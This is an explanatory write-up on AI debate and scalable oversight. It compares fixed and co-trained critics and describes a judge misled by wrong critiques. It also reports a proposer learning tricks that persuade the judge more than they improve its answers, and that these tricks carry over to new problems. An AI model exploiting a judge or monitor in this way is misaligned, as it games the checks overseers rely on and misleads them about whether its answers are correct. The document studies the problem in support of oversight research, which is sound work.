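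In one published example, the judge may have checked very little. A program had to calculate the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. In the simplest relevant case, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a line and has to reach both ends. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The program's formula gives 6. When a weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error, the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. When a strong critique gave the answer as 4, which is also wrong, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

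The correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches an end. Each return trip through the middle then takes two steps and has a 50% chance of reaching the other end, so the walker needs two such trips on average, or four more steps. The strong critique was right that the program fails in this case, but the figure it gave was also wrong. A judge that accepts a false counterexample when the program is wrong could just as easily accept one when the program is correct.

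Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In their preliminary runs, using a fixed critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than using no critic, but they gave no figures for these runs.

The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A proposer that selects from at most 20 draws can do little to exploit a fixed critic, while one that trains for many steps can learn which errors the critic often misses. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't reuse a trick from one question on others. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks generalise easily. When they trained on a fifth of the data, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did.

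Arcadia's fixed critic also had an advantage over a single critique, because the score for an average critic used many critiques of the same solution, which averages out much of the noise. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers separated the effect of this averaging from the effect of selecting damaging critiques. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had almost none except on programming problems with rebuttals. In DeepMind's training, the judge saw one critique per solution.

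The null result is also imprecise. The experiment covered 28 questions, only ten of them in programming, partly because generating the texts cost about $500 per question. Arcadia Alignment says that the data can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from a stronger critic. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate had brought accuracy close to its ceiling, so a better critic could add little. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often listed several errors that weren't real before they found one that was. This may have made the judge suspicious.

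Research outside debate supports training the critic when it can't win by persuasion. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one point on which a text or program is likely to fail, and an external tool checks it. The critic earns a reward only if the check confirms the failure. With a Qwen3-8B model writing eight-sentence biographies, this method reached a factual precision of 0.889 with less than a fifth as many checks as a method that checked every fact, which reached 0.867. *RLAC* also reports that critics that learn during training work better than fixed ones.

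A critic can also become outdated when it isn't competing with the model it critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic to help a writer improve, and alternates between updating the two because the writer's typical mistakes change as it learns. A fixed critic would keep pointing out problems the writer has already overcome.

The findings from DeepMind and Arcadia are therefore compatible if a fixed critic works at first but fails as the proposer learns to get past it. One way to test this would be to train the same proposer in two separate runs, one against a fixed critic and the other against a critic that also learns, with the same word limit and number of critiques per solution. The two runs should have similar accuracy at first. They should diverge when the judge's approval of the proposer facing the fixed critic keeps rising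 but that proposer's accuracy does not.
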